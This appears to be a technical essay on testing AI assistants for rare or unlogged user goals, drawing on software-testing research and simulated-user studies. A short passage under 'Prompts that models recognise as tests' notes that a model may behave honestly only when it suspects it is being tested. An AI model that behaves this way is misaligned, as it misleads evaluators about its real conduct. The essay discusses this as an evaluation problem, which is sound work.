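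Suppose the evidence in the two-goal example suggests only that the worse goal has between 30% and 70% of demand. The failure rate is then between 18.5% and 36.5%. If up to 10% of demand could be for goals that never appear in the log, with unknown failure rates, the range widens to between 16.7% and 42.9%. A wide range can still be useful, since even the lower end of this one is well above the logged 9.1%. Martinez adds that evaluators should justify the set of weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose one that favours a particular system.

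A comparison between two models can be more certain than either model's failure rate, provided both use the same weights. If one model is better on every goal, it ranks first under any weights. Martinez gives an invented example in which the ranking depends on the weights. One system succeeds on 30% of open-ended requests and 90% of requests to check something specific, and the other succeeds on 50% and 60%. The first is better overall if open-ended requests make up less than 60% of the total.

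*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) tests whether reweighting changes the ranking of models in real results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. It weights the subjects in three ways: equally, by number of questions, and with extra weight on science and mathematics. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the leading model stayed about 10 points ahead of the next. Rankings may be less likely to change across academic subjects, because a model that knows more chemistry usually knows more history too. Two assistants with different tools or safety rules are more likely to fail on different goals, so the choice between them may depend on how often people have goals that rarely appear in the logs.

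## What software testing learned about following usage

Decades before chatbots, developers of ordinary software faced a similar choice between testing a program the way customers use it and testing everything it does at least once, however rarely customers need it. Researchers worked out when each approach finds more failures, and when each leaves users with fewer failures after repairs.

### The operational profile

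John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories gave usage-based testing its standard form. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) proposes that developers write an operational profile, which lists a system's operations and the probability that users invoke each one. Testers then test each operation in proportion to its use.

The first three rows of the table come from a profile for a telephone service in slides by Musa (1999). The other two rows are invented, and the last column assumes that a failed emergency call is 500 times as serious as any other failure.

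| Operation | Share of use | Tests out of 1,000, by use | Tests by use and cost of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 18% | 180 | 164 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 17% | 170 | 155 |
| Fax call | 15% | 150 | 136 |
| All other ordinary operations | 49.98% | 499.8 | 454 |
| Emergency call | 0.02% | 0.2 | 91 |

A failure that affects a fraction q of use first appears after 1/q tests on average, so the failures users would meet most often tend to appear first. If a deadline cuts testing short, most remaining failures are ones few users will meet. Miranda and Bertolino (2017) write in *An assessment of operational coverage* that testing by use therefore gives the highest reliability achievable in the time available, and they call it a good strategy "when safety is not an issue".

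Emergency calls show why they add that condition. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial on Musa's method, tells testers to consider how critical an operation is as well as how often it is used. One precise rule is to allocate tests in proportion to an operation's share of use multiplied by the cost of its failure. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) credits this rule to Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, who showed in 1993 that it gives the best upper limit on the expected cost of failures when every test passes. Under this rule, emergency calls get 91 tests.

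The rule helps a rare operation only if someone has listed it and recognised that its failure is serious. In the 520-goal example, every failure counts equally, so each bad goal still gets 0.2 tests on average.

Musa defines a profile as a "complete set" of functions. Engineers compile it with help from customers and other experts while specifying the system, so it can include functions that nobody has used yet, which a usage log can't. But an assistant has no specification that lists everything people might ask of it, so its developers can't compile a complete profile this way.

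### Random testing and partition testing

Chen and colleagues trace the dispute over random testing to two books from the late 1970s. One recommended random testing for a program's final tests, and the other called it "probably the poorest" method of choosing tests. The main alternative was partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into strata, which they call subdomains, and run at least one test from each.

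The purpose was to find failures, and researchers usually compared methods by their chance of finding at least one. If a program has an overall failure rate of R, the chance with n random tests is

1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

If partition testing runs nᵢ tests on subdomain i, which has failure rate fᵢ, the chance is

1 − (1 − f₁)^n₁ × (1 − f₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − fₖ)^nₖ

#### The first simulations

Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing on simulated programs in 1984. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes the experiment and repeats it with variations. The programs had 25 or 50 subdomains. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input, and otherwise failed on less than 5% of inputs. Its share of use was random and unrelated to its failure rate. Partition testing ran one test per subdomain, and random testing ran the same total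 number.

Duran and Ntafos found little difference between partition testing and random testing. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the comparison with 25 subdomains, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. About 32 random tests would find a failure as often as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if defining the subdomains took much work.

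The simulation left out the case that matters most for rare goals, where a system works worst on the requests it seldom gets. Hamlet and Taylor added this case by giving subdomains with high failure rates a smaller share of use. The effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing then fell from about 90% to as low as 77%.

They also simulated programs with 24 "hidden" subdomains and one exposed one. When the overall failure rate was low and each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of failing every time, partition testing was clearly better. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was better. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing has an advantage only when it sends more tests to places where failures are likely. In the 520-goal example, failures are likely on the rare goals.

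#### A case where partitioning wins and one where it loses

In 1991, Weyuker and Jeng analyzed partition testing with algebra instead of simulation. In their model, a program has a fixed set of inputs, some of which always fail. Testers divide the inputs into subdomains and draw independently from each, with every input in a subdomain equally likely. The formulas also work with a subdomain's share of use in place of its size. Partition testing does well in this model if testers group the failing inputs into a subdomain and test it heavily.

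Suppose 90% of requests are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind. The overall failure rate is 2%, and testers can run ten tests. The table shows the chance that they find at least one failure.

| Where the failures are | Ten random tests | Five tests of each kind | Nine common, one rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in the rare kind, which fails 20% of the time | 18.3% | 67.2% | 20.0% |
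| All in the common kind, which fails 2.2% of the time | 18.3% | 10.6% | 18.3% |

Testing both kinds of request equally does much better in the first row but worse in the second because half the tests there go to requests that never fail.

Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing never does worse than random testing if all subdomains have the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this to subdomains of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size, as in the last column. Their result follows from the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. If pᵢ is the share of subdomain i, then

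(1 − f₁)^p₁ × … × (1 − fₖ)^pₖ ≤ p₁(1 − f₁) + … + pₖ(1 − fₖ) = 1 − R

Raising both sides to the power n gives each method's probability of finding no failures, with partition testing on the left. Chen and Yu also proved that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program.

The guarantee brings little benefit in the table, where proportional allocation gains at most 1.7 points. In trials on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, a refined version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Chen and colleagues call the approach conservative and recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are. A tester who suspects that rare requests fail more often has some of that knowledge, and can gain much more by testing those requests heavily.

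#### When a subdomain is due less than one test

Tests can't be allocated in exact proportion when a goal's share is 0.2 tests. Chen and Yu therefore propose an algorithm that gives every subdomain one test, then adds each further test to the subdomain with the fewest tests relative to its size. With 1,000 tests and common goals of equal size, the algorithm produces the stratified design described for the 520-goal example, with one test for each rare goal.

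Chen and Yu proved that their algorithm finds as many failures as possible, on average, when the failures are in the worst places for it. The proof holds only if few inputs fail, but the example log contains far too many failing inputs for it to apply.

A bigger difficulty is that most of this research judged a testing method by its chance of finding at least one failure. An assistant that fails 3.05% of the time is practically certain to fail at least once in 1,000 tests. A proportional sample and the stratified design are therefore equally good by this measure, although the proportional sample reveals about 7 bad goals and the stratified design reveals 40.

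#### Uncertainty about failure rates

The algebra also treats failure rates as fixed numbers. Gutjahr replied in 1999 that testers don't know these rates in advance, and that uncertainty about them favours partition testing.

Suppose an assistant handles ten kinds of request, one of which makes up 99.9% of traffic, and each kind independently has a 1% chance of being completely broken. Ten tests sampled at random from traffic will nearly always all be of the common kind, so they find a failure only about 1% of the time. One test of each kind finds a failure if any of the ten is broken, which happens 9.6% of the time.

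The advantage depends on the kinds breaking independently. If a single flaw broke all ten, both methods would be equally likely to find it. Since the nine rare kinds make up only 0.1% of traffic, most of the extra failures partition testing finds would affect very few users.

### Reliability after repairs

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how often a program fails after developers have repaired everything the tests revealed. It contrasts operational testing, which samples tests according to how the program is used, with "debug testing", which looks for failures where testers expect them. Only a small minority of companies used operational testing at the time. Developers who followed the Cleanroom method generally did no debug testing. Frankl and colleagues say this idea profoundly disturbed experienced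 developers of software such as flight controls.

Their model sorts failing inputs into failure regions, each of which is a set of inputs that a single repair fixes. Suppose region i accounts for a fraction qᵢ of use, and each debug test has a chance dᵢ of hitting it. After T tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rate is

q₁(1 − d₁)^T + q₂(1 − d₂)^T + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)^T

For operational testing, each dᵢ equals qᵢ. With only one region, debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. If a debug test takes more resources than an operational test, then for small d and q, debug testing does better when d times the number of debug tests that can be run exceeds q times the number of operational tests that could be run instead.

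#### Finding more failures but fixing less

When a program has several failure regions, the method that finds more failures can leave users worse off. In one of the paper's examples, a program fails 1.5% of the time because one failure region accounts for 1% of use and five others account for 0.1% each. The developers want a failure rate of 1% or less and can run six tests.

A debug tester runs one test per region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. These tests find at least one failure 97% of the time but reach the target only 4.1% of the time. Six operational tests find a failure 8.7% of the time but reach the target 5.8% of the time, because any of them can hit the large region. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme version "the debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly anyone would meet.

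Debug testing does better if testers have a good idea where a frequent failure is. In another example, one region accounts for 0.1% of use and 19 others for 0.01% each. Debug testers divide their tests equally among 20 subdomains, one for each region. Each test in the subdomain for the 0.1% region has a 5% chance of hitting that region, while each test in the other subdomains has a 0.001% chance of hitting the region there.

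| Tests run | Failure rate after operational testing | Failure rate after debug testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.290% | 0.290% |
| 400 | 0.250% | 0.226% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.070% | 0.190% |

Debug testing soon removes the large failure region and then achieves almost nothing, because the testers misjudged where the other failures were. Operational testing catches up because its random tests eventually hit the small regions too.

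The best target also depends on the number of tests. Frankl and colleagues fix the total chance that a test fails and ask how to divide it among the regions. With a single test, all of it should go to the region users encounter most. As the number of tests grows, more of it should go to rarer regions, and in the limit every region should get the same amount. A team that can run a few hundred tests therefore has more reason to follow usage than one that can replay hundreds of thousands of conversations.

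#### The 520-goal example after repairs

The table uses the same model to compare the two designs for the 520-goal example. It shows the average results of 1,000 tests, assuming that the common goals are equally large, all the failures on any one goal have a single cause, and one repair removes them.

| | Proportional sample | One test for each rare goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common goals repaired | 11.9 | 7.9 |
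| Bad rare goals repaired | 7.4 | 40 |
| Other rare goals repaired | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Total repairs | about 24 | about 70 |
| Failure rate afterwards | 1.86% | 1.67% |

Testing every rare goal leaves users with fewer failures overall, even when each request counts equally. The advantage grows if the failures on each common goal have ten separate causes of equal size, because each repair to a common goal then removes fewer failures. In that case, the final failure rate is 2.77% with the proportional sample and 2.30% when every rare goal is tested.

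But in the table, the design that tests every rare goal needs three times as many repairs, and Frankl and colleagues leave the effort of making repairs out of their model. If the developers have time for only 24 repairs, a proportional sample gets them to 1.86%. The other design would get them to about 2.2%, even if they repaired the common goals first. Following usage is therefore the better choice when developers can make only a limited number of repairs and each one fixes a whole common goal.

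### Combining usage with code coverage

Operational testing finds failures more slowly once the frequent ones have been removed. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues try to prevent this in *Adaptive Coverage and Operational Profile-based Testing for Reliability Improvement* by also recording which code the tests run. Their method first divides tests among a program's functions according to use, then adjusts the division from round to round as failures appear. For each function, it picks the tests that run the code earlier tests have run least.

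They compared the combined method with plain operational testing on 18 versions of four programs, including the search tool Grep and the compression tool Gzip, with faults deliberately inserted in every version. Each comparison used 50 randomly generated usage profiles. In 77 of 96 comparisons, the combined method was more often the first to find every fault that the available tests could reveal. Its lead was statistically significant halfway through testing, but not after 10% or 90% of the tests.

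The follow-up, *Adaptive Test Case Allocation, Selection and Generation* (Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues), covers 16 versions of the same programs. The combined method needed 160 tests on average to find all the detectable faults, while operational testing needed 226. When the researchers generated new tests instead of choosing from existing ones, 1,000 tests found 6.1 faults on average with the combined method and 4.4 without it.

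Plain operational testing still tended to do better during roughly the first fifth of testing. It also did better on three program versions when selecting from existing tests. Bertolino and colleagues suspect that the faults in those versions were concentrated in functions that the profile used heavily, so tests of other functions were wasted.

These comparisons count every fault equally, whether it would affect many users or almost none, which favours methods that target rarely used code. Miranda and Bertolino instead measured how likely the program was to fail on its next use, and they gave the most heavily used third of the code nine times the weight of the least used third. They tried 500 usage profiles on each of three programs and compared test sets of equal size chosen with and without these weights.

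When they chose tests to cover the branches in the code (the alternative paths at each decision), the weights reduced the average remaining chance of failure from 0.98% to 0.37%, but the two approaches tied in more than half of the profiles. Each test set had at most 41 tests. Frankl and colleagues' result about the number of tests is consistent with favouring heavily used code in a small test set and rarely used code in a longer campaign.

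### Which assumptions hold for language models

Frankl and colleagues avoid relying on "faults" in ordinary programs. Programmers can often remove the same failures with many different changes, so nobody can say which part of the code was the fault. A failure region is whatever a repair fixes. This definition can also apply to a language model, which has no faulty line of code that produces its wrong answers about housing law. For an assistant, the repair might be new training data, a changed instruction or an added tool, though developers would have to retest the model to find out which failures it removed.

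Code coverage is harder to apply to language models. A typical model runs much the same calculations for every prompt, so developers can learn almost nothing about which goals a test covers from the lines of code it runs. They have to cover different kinds of requests instead, though code coverage can still help them test the ordinary software around the model, such as the tools an agent calls.

The model also assumes that testers notice every failure. If graders notice only half the failures on rare goals, testing each rare goal once reveals 20 bad goals in the example instead of 40. Programs in the model also always give the same answer to the same input, but an assistant may answer a prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. The formulas still work if f is the chance of failure on a single attempt, but passing a test after a repair no longer proves that the repair worked for that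 prompt.

In the model, usage stays the same whatever the program does, but real users may give up on a goal after failures. That drop in usage doesn't affect debug testers who choose the goal deliberately, since d doesn't depend on how many people still ask for it.

#### Repairs that cause new failures

The least realistic assumption for a language model is that repairs never cause new failures. Fully fixing one bad goal in the example lowers the overall failure rate by 0.016 percentage points. If retraining also raises the failure rate on common goals from 2% to 2.02%, that adds 0.018 points, and users are slightly worse off overall. Detecting such a small increase with two independent samples would take about 4 million common requests for each version of the model.

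Side effects are easier to detect when they add up. If 40 such repairs each raised the failure rate on common goals by 0.02 points, that rate would rise from 2% to 2.8%, and testing each version on about 3,000 common requests would usually be enough to detect the increase. The repairs would have removed 0.64 points of failures on rare goals and added 0.72 points on common ones. Side effects can also be good, as when a tool that looks up local laws fixes several bad goals at once.

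Hamlet and Taylor point out that tests lose their significance once developers have fixed the failures they exposed, so developers can't use those tests to check the repairs for side effects. Passing one test in each of 100 subdomains gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about once in 25 uses. A team that looks for failures on rare goals therefore also needs a fresh sample of ordinary requests after each batch of repairs.

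## Writing test prompts for goals the logs lack

When a log contains no requests for a goal, someone has to write them. The writer can get help choosing requests from a coverage design, a test set that includes every listed kind of request, or every combination of features, at least once, however rarely users ask for it. Many missing goals are unusual combinations of familiar features. For example, a log may contain many questions in Somali and many photographed letters, but no Somali question about a photographed letter.

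### From dimensions to prompts

*AI Evals* recommends starting with the dimensions along which requests vary. For a recipe app, these might be the user's diet, the cuisine and the request's complexity. For a general assistant, they could include the task, the kind of user, the language, constraints on the answer and the tools needed. Developers list values for each dimension and write about 20 combinations by hand. A model then suggests more combinations and, in a separate step, turns each one into a request. Separating the steps makes the phrasing less repetitive. "Vegan, Italian, multi-step" might become a request for a vegan lasagne to prepare a day ahead.

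Developers can also list every combination and discard the ones that make no sense. This takes more work, but a model that suggests combinations freely tends to miss the rare ones these prompts are meant to cover.

#### The category-partition method

Software testers worked this way long before language models. Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, demonstrate it on a command that searches a file for a piece of text. They read the command's specification and pick out seven properties that could affect the result, such as the length of the search text and whether the file exists. They then divide each property into choices. One property has four choices, five have three and one has two, so there are 4 × 3⁵ × 2 = 1,944 combinations.

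Many of these combinations are impossible, such as an empty search text that contains several spaces. Ruling out contradictions leaves 678. If the file doesn't exist, the command should give the same error whatever the search text, so one test of that case is enough. Testing four such errors once each reduces the number to 125, and doing the same for three other special cases reduces it to 40.

Developers of an assistant can make similar cuts, but each one relies on an assumption. If they test an assistant that can't make bank payments with a single payment request in English, they assume it responds the same way in other languages. They would miss a failure if the assistant admits the limitation in English but claims in Polish to have made the payment.

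Ostrand and Balcer also report on a real system with about 35,000 program statements. One engineer wrote specifications for 91 procedures in about three weeks, and the resulting 1,022 tests exposed 39 bugs. A separate group then tested the corrected system and found 61 more problems, 19 of them faults in the program. The coverage tests had missed about a third of the 58 program faults found in total.

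### Covering every pair

The number of combinations grows quickly with each new dimension. Combinatorial testing keeps the number of tests manageable by covering every combination of t values from different dimensions, where t is usually two to six. In pairwise testing (t = 2), every value of each dimension appears at least once with every value of every other dimension.

Suppose developers want to test an assistant on housing questions that vary along four dimensions, with three values for each. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but the nine tests below cover every pair of values from different dimensions.

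| Test | Task | User | Language | Attachment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Explain a rule | Tenant | English | None |
| 2 | Explain a rule | Landlord | Polish | Photo |
| 3 | Explain a rule | Adviser | Somali | PDF |
| 4 | Draft a letter | Tenant | Polish | PDF |
| 5 | Draft a letter | Landlord | Somali | None |
| 6 | Draft a letter | Adviser | English | Photo |
| 7 | Work out a sum owed | Tenant | Somali | Photo |
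| 8 | Work out a sum owed | Landlord | English | PDF |
| 9 | Work out a sum owed | Adviser | Polish | None |

Four dimensions form six pairs, each with nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Covering all 54 requires at least nine tests because each test covers six.

If the assistant always fails when a Somali request comes with a photo, test 7 will fail. To find the cause, developers can change one value of that test at a time. The test will still fail if they change the task or the user, but it will pass if they change the language or the attachment.

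A proportional sample would probably miss this failure. If 0.2% of housing requests are in Somali, 5% include a photo, and the two are unrelated, then only 0.01% are in Somali and include a photo. A sample of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

The nine tests are less reliable at catching failures that depend on three particular values together. They contain 36 of the 108 three-value combinations, so they would miss a failure that occurs only when the assistant drafts a letter in Somali from a photo. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests.

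Testers call such a set a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. The reduction in tests is larger with more dimensions. Twenty inputs with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but one tool covers every pair with 180 tests.

#### How many factors software failures involve

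Pairwise testing is useful only if most failures depend on one or two values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on this from several kinds of software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure took more than six.

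Testing all pairs was less effective for some software. In a planning system for a NASA spacecraft, it found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a range of 50% to 97% across studies. The US standards agency, NIST, therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance on its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. With 20 inputs and ten values each, covering every combination of four could take about 20,000 tests.

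In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Some reports lacked the detail needed to count the conditions behind a failure, and only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had it. A failure that needs seven conditions may also be too rare for anyone to report.

The rule may not carry over to language models. An ordinary program often fails because its code handles a few explicit conditions wrongly, but a language model has no such conditions in its code. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that covering arrays may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, as they can in a long conversation.

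#### Combinatorial tests of prompts

*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, applies these ideas by generating prompts from lists of features. The lists allow too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers compare their search method with one that uses combinations of four features.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much such designs miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures, then changed the picture, the question or both. They used five kinds of change to the picture, such as blurring, and five to the question, such as typos, each at four strengths, for a total of 40 single changes and 400 combinations per question.

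Two of the four were Qwen models. Among questions that they answered correctly in the original form and after each change alone, 26–29% failed under at least one combination of changes. In one example, a model correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained misread characters, but "Brown" when both changes occurred. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so the low average failure rate hid failures that affected more than a quarter of the questions.

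With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Trying the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, so a failure that needs a specific kind and strength in both the picture and the question depends on four values. The 25 tests include only one in 16 of the possible four-value combinations.

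Pairwise coverage is therefore a reasonable start for developers who don't know where failures are likely, but those who do know should use that information. The changes in the study affected only the form of each request, so its results concern rare failures on known questions. They don't show how well pairwise tests would find badly served goals.

### Tests written from a list of abilities

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that made coverage designs familiar to language-model researchers. CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation or names as the rows and three types of test as the columns. The first type uses simple cases with known answers. The second changes something that should not matter, such as a city's name, and checks that the answer stays the same. The third makes a change that should push the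 answer in a known direction.

The last two types can help with unusual goals, because testers don't always need to know the right answer. If an assistant gives two tenants different advice because their names differ, something is probably wrong, though consistent answers can also be wrong.

CheckList found failures that a good average score had hidden. The language model BERT, trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones, was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences containing a negation. But it failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Negation appeared in 18% of the benchmark sentences, so a test design that treated it as a single category would have counted it as covered and missed this failure.

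#### What the list added

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment detection product. The team already used public and in-house benchmarks and had fixed bugs reported by customers over many cycles. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, which revealed many previously unknown bugs, though the paper gives no count. This is evidence that written tests can find failures that years of customer use had not revealed to the team.

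In a small experiment, eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. All had access to existing test data. A third had no other help, a third also got a list of abilities to test, and the rest got both the list and tools for writing templates.

| Average per person | No further help | List of abilities | List and templates |
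| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. People rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new person who re-rated them got nearly the same totals. The models are now very old, so the particular bugs matter less than the finding that people test more broadly when they have a list.

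### Generated scenarios

Newer methods use a model to look for unusual cases. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from an existing benchmark and uses a model to write new ones. The program alternates between broad and local search. For broad search, it groups the questions it has already tried and requests one on a different topic. For local search, it makes small changes to an earlier question to see whether similar ones also cause failures. The model can search the web and run code to check the correct answers.

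To compare the results with existing benchmarks, the researchers sorted failures into clusters with similar topics and errors.

| Model tested | Clusters from existing benchmarks | Clusters from generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 18 |

The generated questions found more clusters, but not simply because they produced more failures. For Llama, the clusters contained about 240 failures from each source. When the researchers pooled equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them, few clusters contained failures from both.

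The cluster counts are still a rough measure. About half of the failures the method found for Claude didn't fit any cluster, and a cluster of similar errors is not necessarily a user goal. The comparison is also with fixed academic benchmarks, which may cover fewer subjects than a usage log.

Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, found a similar advantage when testing programs that language models write from task descriptions. Tests generated to cover the description revealed over 30% more faults than tests generated to cover the code. This supports building tests from what the user asked for, although the study tested programs, not an assistant's answers.

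No published study appears to have compared a coverage design with a sample from the same assistant's log and counted the failures that only one of them found. Existing studies show written tests can reveal failures that other tests miss, but they don't show how many of those failures involve goals missing from a log.

### Simulated users

A single written prompt can't test a task that requires a conversation. Many developers therefore give a language model a goal and have it play the user. This makes it easy to test a goal nobody has requested, but the simulated user may converse differently from a real user.

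Two studies measured the difference with τ-bench, which tests how an agent helps customers with flights or online orders. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customer in 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

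| Measure | People | Simulated users | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Short user messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite user messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Failed tasks where only the agent was at fault | 24.5% | 48.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Failed tasks where only the user was at fault | 62.2% | 40.0% | Seshadri and colleagues |

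Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. They gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. In the retail tasks, the agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the user changed.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse. On tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Part of this gap may be chance, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Even so, developers should check simulated failures as well as successes before drawing conclusions about real users.

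Agents succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American English. Across levels of difficulty, simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 20.3 points for them, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A simulator may therefore be least reliable for people whose way of speaking is uncommon in its training data.

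Better models won't necessarily solve this, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on its similarity to people. The best scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. A prompt designed to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6, because some habits became more realistic and others less so.

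Both studies asked people to act out a task, so the comparison may miss further differences between simulators and customers with real problems. The researchers still consider simulators useful for broad comparisons. They recommend having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard cases and every subject area included, to check whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold.

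### Limits of written tests

A coverage design can't cover a dimension that nobody has listed. If all nine housing prompts concern England, developers can test all 81 combinations and still not discover that the assistant gets Scottish law wrong. They can reduce this problem by asking several people for dimensions and by using outside evidence of demand, such as support tickets. The Microsoft team proposed new abilities after seeing the original list, and the broad search in *ProbeLLM* looks for new topics automatically.

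Logs can also reveal missing dimensions. *E-Test* (Qiu, 2025) uses language models to find cases that arise when ordinary software is in use but that its tests don't cover, then writes tests for them. On 1,975 scenarios, it identified untested cases significantly better than earlier methods. Developers of an assistant could similarly look for logged requests that don't fit any value on their list. The list could still lack a dimension that affects only unlogged requests.

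*AI Evals* advises developers to write automatic graders for errors they have discovered rather than errors they imagine, because a language model can fail in endless ways. This is good advice about grading, since a team could otherwise spend months on graders for failures that never happen. Developers can follow it and still write prompts for unlogged goals by reading the model's answers first and building graders only for the failures they find.

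#### Unrealistic prompts

Generated prompts may be least realistic where logs have the largest gaps. *AI Evals* warns against relying on them for specialised documents, languages with little training data, high-stakes subjects and underrepresented groups of users. A question that a model writes for a Somali tenant may be too formal, or may leave out the detail that makes the real question hard.

Developers can ask Somali-speaking tenants or housing advisers to write the requests, or at least to correct them. They can also reuse the structure of logged requests, including the spelling mistakes, missing information and attachments, and change only the goal. If an assistant fails on a clear, complete request, it will probably also fail on a vague one for the same goal. Passing the clear request is weaker evidence that it will pass the vague one.

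#### Prompts that models recognise as tests

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests as tests but few replayed conversations, so a written prompt may not show how a model behaves in real use. This is a serious problem when testing for deception, because the model may behave honestly only when it suspects a test. It matters less when the failure comes from a missing fact or tool, since recognising a test doesn't supply either. The close agreement between the Petri and WildChat rankings suggests that artificial conversations can still be useful for comparing models. Developers can make recognition less likely by placing the new request in a realistic conversation with ordinary files.

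#### Missing frequencies

The failure rate on written prompts depends on which prompts the developers chose. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 36% of the questions that *ProbeLLM* generated from one benchmark, but the program searches for failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often users encounter them.

Developers who don't know how common a goal is can still report that the assistant usually fails on it. They may also be able to judge how much the failure matters without a precise figure. For example, a wrong answer about an eviction deadline could justify a repair even if few people ask.

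### Combining logged and written cases

Developers can reuse logged requests as test prompts and write new ones only for the gaps. They first sort the logged requests by the dimensions in their design and calculate combinatorial coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a related measure that compares the combinations in two data sets.

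Suppose the housing log contains every pair in the example except those involving Somali. It then covers 45 of the 54 pairs, or 83%. Tests 3, 5 and 7 cover the nine missing pairs, so the developers need to write only three prompts to complete the pairwise design. For the other pairs, they can use real requests with their original wording.

Evaluators should test more than one prompt for each important gap and report results from logged prompts and written prompts separately. To see why, suppose the 520-goal example also includes 30 goals that users have but have never asked for help with, and the assistant fails on 80% of requests for 24 of them and 5% of requests for the other six.

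The developers test 1,000 logged requests, with one for each rare goal, and three written prompts for each of the 30 missing goals. On average, they would get these results:

| Source of tests | Number of tests | Result to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log, weighted by traffic | 1,000 | Failure rate of 3.05%, with a standard error of 0.57 points |
| Written prompts | 90 | About 22 of 30 goals failed at least two of three tests |

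Pooling all 1,090 tests would give a failure rate of about 12%. That rate depends on how many tests the developers chose to run for each goal, so it reflects neither the mix of goals in the log nor the mix of goals users have.

If the developers have evidence of demand, they can add a third result. Suppose users would make as many requests for each missing goal as they now make for each rare goal in the log. The 30 missing goals would then add 0.6% to the number of requests, and the overall failure rate would be about 3.4%. If demand for each were five times as high, the rate would be about 4.9%. The developers could report this range along with the share of requests they assumed for each goal.

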